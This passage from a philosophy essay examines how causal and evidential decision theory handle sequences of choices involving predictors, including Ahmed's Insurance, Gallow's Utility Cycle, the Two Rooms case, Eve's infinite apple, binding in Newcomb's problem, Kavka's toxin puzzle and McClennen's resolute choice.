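If she counted the link between her choice and the signature both now and later, taking a box now would be worth \$10,000 and waiting would be worth \$11,000. If she ignored the link both times, the better box would be worth at least \$500,000 now and \$1,000 more if she waited, so she would accept the money either way. The mixed approach does worse here than both consistent approaches, whereas in the opt-out case the buyer's mixed approach did better than ignoring the link throughout.

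### Blaming the later choice

Causal decision theorists can reply that paying 20 cents to avoid losing 25 cents on average is sensible, so if anything is wrong, it is Tuesday's purchase. Their critics largely agree. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who followed EDT on Monday would also pay if he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday. Spencer likewise thinks that an agent who expects to pick an empty box is right to prefer Room 1, and that the agent's mistake is being disposed to choose as CDT recommends once in Room 2.

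A variant that Oesterheld and Conitzer mention for a different purpose supports this reply. Monday's offer goes instead to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and beliefs. If she knows that he will buy a box, she should obviously pay. He has no more control over his choice on Tuesday than she does, so it is hard to see why he should act differently when the offer comes to him.

This is a good defence of predicting one's later choices, but not of CDT, because CDT also recommends the purchase. Even without Monday's offer, the buyer makes a single choice that costs him 25 cents on average. He could accept that cost and question whether a theory's winnings are a good test of it. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson argues that for almost any two decision theories there are cases in which one does better on average than the other, and describes a dynamic choice in which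 EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can win everywhere, since someone could always reward people for following a different one. Their more specific complaint is that the buyer loses money to another person although he could have declined to deal with her.

Ahmed's case is also hard to answer this way, because nothing is wrong with the later choice. In five minutes the agent will choose between two boxes, and even an evidential agent would be indifferent between them. If refusing the \$1,000 is a mistake, the mistake must be in how she compares choosing now with choosing later.

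### Gaining control of the purchase

A more ambitious reply is that the buyer gains control of the purchase between Monday and Tuesday, and that this change matters. Schwarz makes this argument about a related case in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post about a book by Ahmed. Evaluating a whole plan as if one could choose it means imagining control that one lacks. So the best plan can differ from the best series of individual choices even if the agent's desires stay the same and the agent gets no news in between.

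This may not be the right kind of change. The brain scan in Newcomb's problem ends the agent's influence over the contents of a box. On Tuesday, the buyer gains control over which box he buys, but not over what the seller put in it. A causal decision theorist can answer that control over the purchase is enough. The buyer has to hold the prediction fixed when he compares the effects of buying box 1 and buying box 2, but he has no reason to hold anything fixed when he forecasts which one he will buy. He also doesn't contradict himself, because on both days he believes that the box he buys will probably be empty.

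This explains why the two calculations differ, and it follows from the view that later choices lie outside present control, but it doesn't show that the purchase is wise. The buyer's new control gives him no reason to expect a better result than he forecast on Monday. On Tuesday he acts on a figure of 50 cents while believing that he will probably lose a dollar. In Ahmed's case, the agent is as likely to end up with the empty box if she chooses now as if she waits. CDT leads her to refuse the \$1,000 because she controls only the present choice, but that is not a good reason to refuse it.

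### Coins and indecision

The problem disappears if the seller can't predict the buyer's choice. If the buyer tosses a fair coin to pick a box and the seller can only guess how it will land, he gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. But Oesterheld and Conitzer note that CDT never gives him a reason to toss it. If he thinks each box is equally likely to contain the money, then box 1, box 2 and the coin all look equally good, so he could break the tie alphabetically and remain perfectly predictable. Even a small advantage for one box, such as an extra cent that the seller always puts in it, might make him prefer that box to the coin.

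A seller can also discourage the buyer from tossing a coin. If she leaves both boxes empty whenever she *predicts* a toss, the buyer may suspect that they are empty and sensibly buy nothing. But if she can watch him and removes the money when she *sees* him toss a coin, tossing is worth about −\$1, so he never does it and the original problem returns. This is far-fetched, though perhaps no more so than predicting him. Some agents also can't make themselves unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a deterministic computer program whose source code the seller has. Randomising therefore helps some buyers against some sellers, but it isn't a general defence of CDT.

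Another reply is that a choice must be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the best expected effects supposing the agent has decided on it. None of the buyer's options meets this requirement. If he decides on box 1, he becomes at least 75% confident that the money is in box 2, so buying box 2 looks better, and vice versa. If he decides to buy neither, he becomes 75% confident that both are full, so buying either one has an expected value of at least 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25.

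In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, he makes a profit on average, as with the coin, and even does better than an evidential buyer. He then has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. If the seller can foresee it, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, but he can also understand the view that the norms of rationality are silent here. On that view, paying on Monday is fine if the buyer for some reason expects to buy a box.

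Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that the seller predicts the purchase itself, so only Schwarz's answer to a seller who can foresee the outcome applies to their case. The claim that buying nothing is better looks right, but ratifiability doesn't support it, because buying nothing isn't ratifiable either. The position that CDT recommends no act at all is easier to defend. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz suggests that when no act is rational to choose, some process below the level of deliberation may settle what the agent does. CDT then no longer *recommends* a series of choices that is certain to lose money. But the buyer gets no advice on Tuesday, and on Monday he has to forecast a process that he can't reason about in the usual way.

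Ahmed considers Joyce's more recent version of CDT, in which an agent revises her credences as she notices which options she is inclined towards, until her credences stabilize. This version doesn't help in Ahmed's case. The agent can reach a stable state in which she is torn between taking A now and taking B now, each worth \$500,000 to her, but none in which she accepts the \$1,000.

### Imprecise credences

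The derivation of the 50-cent profit assumes that the buyer has exact credences about the prediction, but perhaps he shouldn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might instead use a set of credence functions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judge each option by the function that gives it the lowest expected value. Suppose his credence that either box contains money ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest expected value of buying either box is then 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, and buying neither is worth 0. He buys neither on Tuesday, and since he foresees this on Monday, he doesn't pay to cancel.

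In Newcomb's problem, he would still take both boxes, because doing so is worth \$1,000 more on every credence function in the set. In the Frustrater, the same pessimistic rule favours the envelope if each box's lowest expected value across the set is less than \$40. An agent who expects to take the envelope has no reason to avoid Room 2.

Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, show how hard it is to favour both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. They double the money in the Frustrater's boxes to \$200 and let the agent either take the envelope for free or pay \$20 for it. A second predictor has added \$40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicted that she would pay. Someone who favours both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater should presumably take the envelope for free here. EDT recommends paying, CDT recommends a box,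 and no weighted average of their values recommends the free envelope. The pessimistic rule does recommend it if the agent's credences range widely enough, because at worst a box is worth close to 0, paying is worth 20, and taking the envelope for free is worth 40.

The range of credences must be wide. In Ahmed's case, if the agent's lowest credence that the million is in a given box is 0.2, taking that box now has an expected value of at least \$200,000, so she still turns down the \$1,000. She accepts it only if her lowest credence for each box is close to 1%, her chance of ending up with the million if she signs. The result also depends on the rule for using a set of credences. A rule that permitted any option that comes out best on at least one credence function in the set would never permit the envelope in the Frustrater.

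The decision to buy neither box is also unstable. Once the buyer has made it, he has good evidence that the seller predicted it and filled both boxes. If he updates on that evidence, each box is worth at least 1.25 to him, and he should change his mind. To avoid this, his credences have to stay imprecise until he acts. This is reasonable if Levi is right that a deliberating agent has no credences about its present options, but not if Joyce is right that the agent should use what it learns from its own inclinations. For those who side with Levi and can accept the pessimism, imprecise credences are the most promising of these replies, although they replace expected utility maximization, which is a considerable change to CDT.

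### Aversion to risk

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, keeps exact credences but changes how the agent handles risk. The envelope is safe and the boxes are gambles, so the feeling that she should take the envelope may just be caution. In Lara Buchak's theory, a risk-averse agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. Solomon uses r(p) = p².

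Suppose the agent gives credence 0.5 to the Frustrater having predicted the envelope and 0.25 to each box. If she takes a box, she has a 0.75 chance of at least \$50 and a 0.25 chance of \$100. The box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, which is less than the envelope's 40, so she takes the envelope. Because she can predict this at the doors, she enters Room 2.

Solomon acknowledges that this doesn't hold for all credences. An agent who is sure that the Frustrater predicted the envelope is also sure that each box contains \$50, so she should take a box. If she keeps revising her credences in light of her own inclinations, and the predictor is 90% accurate, Solomon finds that she becomes indifferent between all three options, with a credence of about 0.85 that she will take the envelope and 0.07 for each box. Solomon counts this as a success, since she will most likely take the envelope.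 But if those credences are her forecast at the doors, she has about a 13% chance of ending up with nothing, which matters to her because she is risk-averse. By the same formula, Room 2 is worth about 30 to her, so she takes the \$35 after all.

The reply also depends on the amounts of money. When the boxes contain \$200, at least one of them is always worth 50 or more to an agent with Solomon's risk function, so she never takes the envelope. Borchert and Spencer argue that doubling the money does not weaken the case for the envelope, because the predictor frustrates her just as reliably. They make this point against Gallow's proposed alternative to CDT, which recommends the envelope when the boxes contain \$100 and a box when they contain \$200.

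A seller could exploit a risk-averse buyer in the same way. If the seller is 90% accurate and the prize is \$8, a buyer who is evenly split between the predictions "box 1" and "box 2" values a box at 8 × 0.5² − 1 = 1, while an observer expects him to lose 20 cents. In Ahmed's case, an agent with this attitude to risk who is evenly split between the boxes values taking one now at 250,000 and waiting at 1,100. Risk aversion can explain some people's preference for the envelope, but CDT still treats present and later choices differently.

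Causal decision theorists who think it irrational to be risk-averse about utility itself could dismiss the preference for the envelope as a common mistake. Solomon admits that the preference for Room 2 is harder to dismiss, since caution doesn't obviously explain why people think it wrong to settle for \$35. Causal decision theorists might turn to Gerard Rothfus's plan-based version of CDT, or add Two Rooms to the sequences of choices in which CDT was already known to lead to avoidable losses.

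## Sure losses across two choices, and the comparison with two people

When the buyer pays 20 cents to cancel the sale, a causal decision theorist can blame the loss on the purchase the buyer is trying to avoid. That reply is harder to give in Ahmed's Insurance, Spencer's adaptation of Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example. The agent makes two choices and loses money however the world turns out, even though almost everybody would make the second choice as she does.

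An agent can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that holds \$10. The opaque box holds either \$50 or a debt of \$50 that she must repay. A reliable predictor put the \$50 there if it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, and the debt if it predicted that she would take both. Before she looks inside, she must also bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins \$25 or loses \$75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins \$75 or loses \$25. She knows all of this from the outset.

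| | Opaque box holds \$50 | Opaque box holds the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box, bet on the predictor | 75 | −125 |
| Take only the opaque box, bet against the predictor | 25 | 25 |
| Take both boxes, bet on the predictor | −15 | −15 |
| Take both boxes, bet against the predictor | 135 | −65 |

In the third row, she loses \$15 in both states. If the \$50 is there, she collects \$60 from the boxes, but the predictor was wrong about her and she loses \$75 on the bet. If the debt is there, she loses \$40 on the boxes and wins \$25 on the bet. The second row instead gives her a gain of \$25 in both states.

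A sophisticated chooser starts with the bet. If she thinks the predictor is 90% reliable, betting on it is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15, and betting against it is worth −15. She will bet on the predictor if she is more than 75% confident in it, and EDT recommends the same.

At the first stage, then, she takes it as given that she will bet on the predictor. Taking both boxes is worth −15 for certain. If q is her credence that the opaque box holds \$50, taking only that box is worth

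75q − 125(1 − q) = 200q − 125

This is below −15 whenever q is below 0.55. When q is 0.5, it is −25, so under CDT she takes both boxes, bets on the predictor and loses \$15. She cannot change the prediction, but she can make it come true, and she knows she is about to bet \$75 that it is true.

If q is above 0.55, she takes only the opaque box and ends up with \$75 or −\$125. That is not a sure loss, but she would have had \$60 more in either state if she had taken both boxes and bet against the predictor. So whatever her credence, CDT leads her to make a pair of choices that is worse in every state than another pair.

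### Where the credence comes from

The value of q depends on what the agent expects herself to do. If c is her credence that she will take only the opaque box, and the predictor is 90% reliable, then q = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c. Either decision supports itself once she has made it. If c starts below about 0.56, she is on course for the sure loss. As she settles on taking both boxes, q falls towards 0.1 and the value of taking only the opaque box falls towards −105. If c starts higher, she settles on taking only the opaque box, and its value rises towards 55 as q rises towards 0.9.

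Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*, uses this feature to question whether CDT really leads to a sure loss. He discusses a smaller, related case called Psycho Insurance. Pressing a button costs \$1 if a predictor foresaw it and pays \$1 if not. The agent can then take a bet that wins 50 cents if the prediction was right and loses \$1.50 if it was wrong. Someone who presses and then bets loses 50 cents either way. Ahmed points out that CDT recommends pressing if the agent's credence that the predictor expected her to press is above 0.5. Schwarz replies that her initial credence doesn't matter much, since she should revise it as she deliberates. On his preferred version of CDT, an agent with several self-supporting decisions available should settle on the best of them. In Psycho Insurance, the best is to leave the button unpressed, which she expects to bring her 50 cents once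 she has bet. By the same rule, she would take only the opaque box in Ahmed's Insurance.

This rule avoids the sure loss, but it is an addition to CDT and not obviously a causal one. The two self-supporting decisions in Ahmed's Insurance are worth 55 and −15 mainly because they are correlated with different contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot influence. If she begins evenly split, nothing she can bring about gives her a reason to move to the better decision.

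More permissive versions of CDT allow any self-supporting decision, and Schwarz suspects that even these might avoid the sure loss. In Ahmed's Insurance, his argument would be that an agent who has decided to take both boxes is confident that the opaque box holds the debt. If she then took only that box, she might still believe in the debt, conclude that the predictor had made a mistake, and bet that the predictor was wrong. She would finish with \$25, whereas taking both boxes leaves her with −\$15, so the decision to take both is not self-supporting. Schwarz says only that this is defensible, and it requires her to update her beliefs in an unusual way. If she updates by the conditional probabilities she already has, she will treat her surprising choice as a sign that the predictor foresaw it, and bet on the predictor as before.

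### From single acts to sequences

Ahmed targets the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, that doing so is certain to leave the agent \$1,000 better off. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states the underlying principle that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that it would leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. (The words "she can identify" are needed because after any gamble some option will turn out to have been better.) In his 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences. It says that an agent should not make a series of choices if she knows in advance that it would leave her worse off than some series she can identify.

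CDT violates the second principle. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists have no good reason to hold the first one either, and calls it "completely unmotivated". If he is right, their problem goes beyond the \$15 loss, because the first principle is their main reason for taking both boxes.

An agent who follows EDT in Ahmed's Insurance also violates the second principle. She takes only the opaque box, because she expects 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 125 = 55 from it, and she bets on the predictor. She too could have had \$60 more in either state. But she doesn't accept the first principle, since she takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so she loses nothing she values by violating the second. She also avoids the sure loss.

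In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) blames the idea that agents have a special view of the acts they are contemplating, from which they cannot see, or may disregard, evidential connections that are plain to an observer. A friend who heard that the agent had taken both boxes would become 90% confident that the opaque box holds the debt. The agent relies on the same inference a minute later when she places her bet, and leaves it out only while she is choosing the boxes. Her choices don't fit together for the same reason as the buyer's in the opt-out case, which is that each of them uses the link between act and prediction at one time and ignores it at another. The buyer uses it beforehand and ignores it when he buys, while the agent here ignores it first and uses it afterwards.

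### Paying for a box that was free

The sure loss in Ahmed's Insurance depends on the agent's credences. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a case, Utility Cycle, in which CDT leads the agent to throw money away whatever she expects herself to do. Three boxes hold money or bills according to a prediction, as follows.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
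| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Whichever box she ends up with, there is an 80% chance that the predictor predicted that box and a 10% chance that it predicted each of the other two.

An assistant fetches the box for her, and the prediction is about the box the assistant finally takes. She asks for A. The assistant offers to bring B instead for \$60 and says C is no longer available. If the prediction was A or B, then B is \$100 better than A. If it was C, then B is \$200 worse, but the chance of that is only 10% now that she can't end up with C. Her expected gain from switching is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 dollars before the fee. This figure doesn't depend on how likely she thinks she is to switch, so according to CDT she should pay the \$60.

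If she had asked for B, the assistant would have offered C on the same terms, and if she had asked for C, the assistant would have offered A. She can know this from the start, and she will end up paying whichever box she asks for first. The boxes are worth nothing on average, so she loses \$60 each time she plays.

If the offer to switch were the only choice, causal decision theorists could give their usual reply about Newcomb's problem. The predictor tends to foresee the switch, so A would usually have cost people who switch \$100, and they did well to pay \$60 to get rid of it. This reply fails once the first choice is included, because whatever the prediction was, the agent could have asked for B then, kept it, and had the same box with the same contents without paying the \$60.

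In another version, she decides whether to pay the fee first. If she pays nothing, she can take A or turn it down and choose between B and C. If she pays \$60, she can take B or turn it down and choose between A and C. When only two boxes are left, CDT prefers B to A, A to C, and C to B. So if she hasn't paid, she predicts that she would choose C after turning down A, and she takes A. If she has paid, she predicts that she would choose A after turning down B, and she takes B. Her first choice is therefore in effect between A for free and B for \$60, and she pays. Yet she could have had B for free by paying nothing, turning down A and then choosing B.

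Gallow rejects orthodox CDT but accepts the weak rule that generates these payments. Under this rule, an agent choosing between two options must take one of them if it would have the better expected effects whichever she chose. Gallow therefore has to defend the payments, and does so by comparing the agent to several people.

### The later self as a second player

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two people does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If both defect, few causal decision theorists would say that either has reasoned badly, because each made the best of a situation that the other partly controlled. Spencer follows Ahmed in treating the sequence of choices as a game, and sets out Ahmed's Insurance as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves.

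| | Later self bets on the predictor | Later self bets against the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes only the opaque box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Earlier self takes both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The first number in each cell is the value of that pair of choices to the earlier self, who thinks the \$50 and the debt equally likely. The second is its value to the later self, who has seen which boxes she took and is 90% confident that the predictor predicted this correctly. For example, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor is worth 0.5 × 135 − 0.5 × 65 = 35 to the earlier self and 0.1 × 135 − 0.9 × 65 = −45 to the later self.

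The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whatever the later self does, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whatever the earlier self did. Together they lose \$15 when they could have had \$25. Spencer thinks that both choices are rational, and that a perfectly rational person can therefore be open to this kind of loss.

The case has exactly this form only when q is between 0.45 and 0.55. Below 0.45, the earlier self would take only the opaque box if she could rely on the later self to bet against the predictor. She can't, so the pair of choices that guarantees a loss is still the only pair that neither self would change alone.

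Schwarz uses the comparison to answer Ahmed. The principle about single acts has a clear rationale, that an agent should make the most of the decision in front of her, but this rationale doesn't extend to groups. If two people both defect, each would have done better if both had cooperated, and better still by defecting while the other cooperated, but neither person can bring about those results. An agent at one choice point doesn't directly control what she does at another, so Schwarz thinks a principle about sequences is no more plausible than one about groups.

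This seems to me the right thing to say about Ahmed's inference, if the earlier argument about control is correct.

 It blocks the step from single acts to sequences, though it doesn't yet show that the loss itself is innocent.

### Eve and the apple

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends a more extreme loss in the same way, using an example that needs no predictor. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, speeding up so that he offers them all within an hour. Eve's first priority is to stay in the Garden of Eden, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible. She can take any finite number of pieces and stay, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave.

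Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece has no influence on her choices about the others. If she will take infinitely many of the others, refusing this piece won't save her, and if she will take only finitely many, taking it will do no harm. Either way she is better off taking it. The same goes for every piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10, so Eve ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused everything. EDT leads her to the same result if she sees no evidential link between her choices.

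Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to do this. To make it easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece and cares only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and the others should reason likewise. He might notice that he is similar to them, so refusing his piece would be a sign that they will refuse theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, don't count that as a reason to refuse.

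They also don't think it would help Eve to resolve to stop after a million pieces, because when she got there she would have a compelling reason to take one more. They reject the idea that her sequence of choices could be irrational even though each choice is rational. In their view, agents face decisions one at a time, and a rule that applied only to the whole sequence would give Eve no motive at any point. They say people in her position suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

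They limit this defence with the case of Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he always says "0". If he could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, he was irrational not to form it. The defence therefore applies only to agents whose present choices, including their resolutions, have no useful influence on their later ones.

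### Evidential losses

Gallow calls the agent's losses in Utility Cycle an *intrapersonal tragedy of the commons*. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone contributes to ruining a shared resource, although each person acts sensibly. The name fits the first version of the case only loosely, because only the later self ever pays the fee and the earlier self can do nothing about it.

Gallow adds that followers of EDT have this problem too. Suppose one of them is choosing between two boxes on behalf of an orphan, Oliver. Box L holds \$100 if a predictor foresaw that she would take it, and otherwise nothing. Box M always holds \$10 more than L. The predictor is 90% reliable, so she values L at \$90 and M at 0.9 × \$10 + 0.1 × \$110 = \$20. Oliver can see into the boxes and wants to tell her what they hold. If he did, she would take M, because she would no longer learn anything about the contents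 from her own choice. She therefore prefers not to listen, even if the organisers take \$60 from Oliver as a penalty for her refusal, since \$90 − \$60 is still more than \$20. If she had listened and taken M, Oliver would have had \$70 more, whatever the prediction was.

Here an evidential agent pays to avoid her own later choice, and her tastes don't change either. Listening would have given her new information, though, while the agent in Ahmed's Insurance learns only what she herself has done. Still, the example makes it harder to treat such losses as a special defect of CDT. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) goes further and argues that, on the assumptions behind these charges, any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces a similar charge. Gallow points out that causal decision theorists who excuse their own losses can no longer endorse Ian Wells's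 argument against EDT, which uses a sequence of choices.

### Where the comparison strains

The two selves in Ahmed's Insurance want the same money to reach the same person, whereas prisoners in a dilemma usually each want a short sentence for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice distinguishes people so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns from people who have such concerns but serve them badly. Inconsistent choices may be unavoidable for the first sort, but the agent in Ahmed's Insurance belongs to the second, because at both stages she wants to finish with as much money as possible.

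Shared aims would remove the dilemma if the two selves also agreed on what each pair of choices was worth. When two players share a finite table with one payoff per cell, neither gains by moving away from the cell with the highest payoff. If both selves used the earlier self's figures, they could settle on taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, worth 35. If both used the later self's figures, they could settle on taking only the opaque box and betting on the predictor, worth 55. They end up with −15 because they use different figures, and the figures differ only because CDT disregards what a choice indicates while the agent is making it. CDT therefore helps to create the conflict, whereas in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma the conflict exists before anyone applies a decision theory.

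Better communication between the two selves wouldn't help, because the earlier self already foresees the bet and the later self remembers everything the earlier one knew. The earlier self could ask the later one, in a note, to bet against the predictor, but the later self would still be 90% confident that the predictor was right. If the note did change her bet, the bet would be partly an effect of her earlier choice to write it, and she would no longer be in the position the defence describes.

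It is also doubtful that her inability to bind herself is her only problem. If she could fix her bet in advance and q were 0.5, then of the four pairs of choices she would value taking both boxes and betting against the predictor most, at 35, above even the pair that guarantees \$25. An observer who trusts the predictor would expect her to lose \$45 by betting against it in this way. The power to bind herself would let her avoid the sure loss, but she might take on a larger average loss. (Her credences may shift as she leans towards the plan, in which case no plan is stable.) Eve's case is different, because binding herself to a large finite number of pieces would solve her problem. Meacham argues that an agent's inability to bind herself does not excuse a decision theory at all.

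The comparison works better if the two people share their aims, like the couple in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, and have the same beliefs and bank account. Suppose the wife chooses the boxes and the husband places the bet. As an observer, he hopes to hear that she has taken only the opaque box, because he would then expect \$55. But if he could choose for her, under CDT he would hold the contents of the opaque box fixed and take both boxes, just as she does. So the special view that Ahmed objects to comes with control over a choice, and another person with that control would have it too.

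After the couple have lost their \$15, neither can say that the other should have acted differently. By then both are 90% confident that the box held the debt. If she had taken only that box and he had still bet on the predictor, they would expect to have lost \$105. If he had bet against the predictor after she took both, they would expect to have lost \$45. Only a change in both choices would have helped. This is the strongest point in favour of the defence, and it applies equally to one person at two times. It won't persuade evidential decision theorists, who think that the wife was wrong to take both boxes and that the agent makes the same mistake.

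### Why Spencer treats Two Rooms differently

Spencer accepts the defence for Ahmed's Insurance but does not think it helps in Two Rooms, where an agent who follows CDT takes \$35 in Room 1 because she expects to choose an empty box in Room 2. Suppose she thinks boxes A and B are equally likely to hold the \$100. The same method of assigning values gives this table, where the earlier self chooses the room and the later self chooses what to take.

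| | Earlier self chooses Room 1 | Earlier self chooses Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Later self would take box A or box B | 35, 35 | 50, 50 |
| Later self would take the envelope | 35, 35 | 40, 40 |

The two selves agree about every cell in the table, and both rank everything in Room 2 above Room 1, so no conflict between them could explain the choice of Room 1. Spencer thinks the table only makes that choice more puzzling, and still holds that the choice counts against CDT.

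A causal decision theorist could object that the table has the wrong numbers for the earlier self, because at the doors she should use what her later choice would indicate about the contents. With the credences that made Room 2 worth 26 to her, the entries for A and B in Room 2 become 26 for the earlier self and stay at 50 for the later one. The earlier self would then enter Room 2 if she could trust the later self to take the envelope, but once inside, the later self prefers a box. They end up with 35, although both would rather have the envelope's 40.

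This restores the causal decision theorist's conflict between two selves, but the cases differ in what the later self thinks after she acts. In Ahmed's Insurance, she stands by her bet after placing it, and given that bet she has no regrets about the boxes. In Utility Cycle, after paying to switch to B, she values that choice at −60 and staying with A at −70, so she doesn't regret switching. In Two Rooms, as soon as she has taken a box, she agrees with her earlier self that it is worth only 26, less than the envelope she left behind. The buyer in the opt-out case is in the same position once he has paid for a box. Someone who defects in a real prisoner's dilemma at least believes afterwards that defecting was better for him, so the defence suits Ahmed's Insurance and Utility Cycle better than Two Rooms or the sale of the boxes.

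## Binding oneself and choosing whole plans

If an agent could fix her later choices today, they would be options, and she wouldn't have to predict them. Arntzenius and colleagues say Eve loses the Garden because she can't bind herself in this way. Other philosophers think an agent who can't bind herself can still do better than CDT allows, by choosing a whole plan and keeping to it, or by acting as she would have bound herself to act.

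### Committing before the prediction

Suppose the being in Newcomb's problem will scan an agent's brain on Friday and offer her the boxes on Saturday. On Thursday she can bind herself to taking only the opaque box, and the scan will detect whether she has done so. The prediction is again 99% likely to be right. If she binds herself, she expects \$990,000. If she doesn't, she predicts she will take both boxes and expects \$11,000. Under CDT, she should pay up to \$979,000 on Thursday to be bound.

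Once the scan is over, the commitment can only cost her the \$1,000 in the transparent box, because she will take both boxes on Saturday if she is free to. If she has bound herself, CDT recommends paying up to \$1,000 on Friday night to get out of the commitment.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes binding as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. On his view, an agent who bound herself on Thursday ends up with one box on Saturday, but she doesn't *decide* to take one box. CDT can therefore recommend the commitment without recommending taking one box.

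Meacham distinguishes this kind of binding, which adds an option on Thursday, from willpower. Unlimited willpower wouldn't help a follower of CDT. She would carry out any plan she made, but carrying out a plan to take one box on Saturday would mean she was no longer following CDT.

Binding also has to come early enough. If the being made its prediction before she was born, nothing she does can influence it, so CDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not she can bind herself. Agents who follow EDT also lose out when both boxes are transparent, unless they can bind themselves before looking inside. Meacham points out that if we don't count losses that only unbound agents suffer against a theory, this helps EDT more than CDT in the argument about whose followers end up richer.

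Binding can be useful even when the prediction was made long ago. In an example Meacham takes from Reed Richter, Death predicted whether a man would go to Aleppo or Damascus and made an appointment to meet him in the predicted city. The man is halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, and jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert at nightfall, five hours from now. As he walks towards Aleppo, he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He goes back and forth for four hours before heading for whichever city is nearer. If he had been able to bind himself, he would have picked a city and spent those four hours in a tavern.

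Meacham doesn't think the man's inability to bind himself excuses CDT. Someone who can bind himself faces a different decision problem, and how well a theory does in that problem is irrelevant to how well it does in this one. Being omniscient would also help, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't. Meacham would excuse CDT only if no other rule could do better without binding.

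### The toxin puzzle

If the agent cannot bind herself on Thursday, she might try simply *intending* to take one box and hope that the scan detects the intention. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, explains why this is hard. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. If it detects the intention, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

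You would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. Since you know this tonight, you expect not to drink, and it seems you can't intend to do something you expect to decide against. The contract rules out hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink and other such incentives, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the details. There is also no evidence that previous winners were the ones who drank, as there is in Newcomb's problem for the corresponding choice.

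Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than a command a person can give herself at will. Reasons for acting limit what people can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. A reward for forming an intention is not a reason to carry it out.

The puzzle arises under EDT as well as CDT. By the afternoon you know whether you have been paid, so drinking the toxin would give you no new evidence about the money, and pouring it away is the better choice under both theories. If forming the intention to drink were an option tonight, it would be the better choice under both.

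An agent who expects to follow CDT on Saturday is in the same position on Thursday. She would like to intend to take one box, but she foresees that on Saturday taking both will look \$1,000 better. The buyer has a similar problem on Monday, when he would like to refuse the seller's offer to cancel and resolve to buy nothing on Tuesday. Unlike Kavka's toxin drinker, who profits from the intention alone and would do best to abandon it, the buyer benefits from his resolution only if he keeps it.

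### Resolute choice

In lecture notes on Bratman's work, Holton (2009, *Strength of Will*) identifies two principles behind the toxin puzzle. According to the *linking principle*, you shouldn't form an intention that you believe you rationally ought to revise when the time comes. According to the *standard view*, what you ought to do at that time depends on how you will rank your options then. Anyone who accepts both principles will be a sophisticated chooser and won't intend to drink the toxin.

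Edward McClennen rejects the standard view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the best-known defence of resolute choice. He thinks that an agent who has adopted a good plan can have reason to carry it out even though another option looks better when considered afresh. This means giving up *separability*, the condition that what you should do at a choice point doesn't depend on the choices you faced earlier or might have faced instead. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* describes McClennen and David Gauthier as the most prominent philosophers to hold that the prize can be won.

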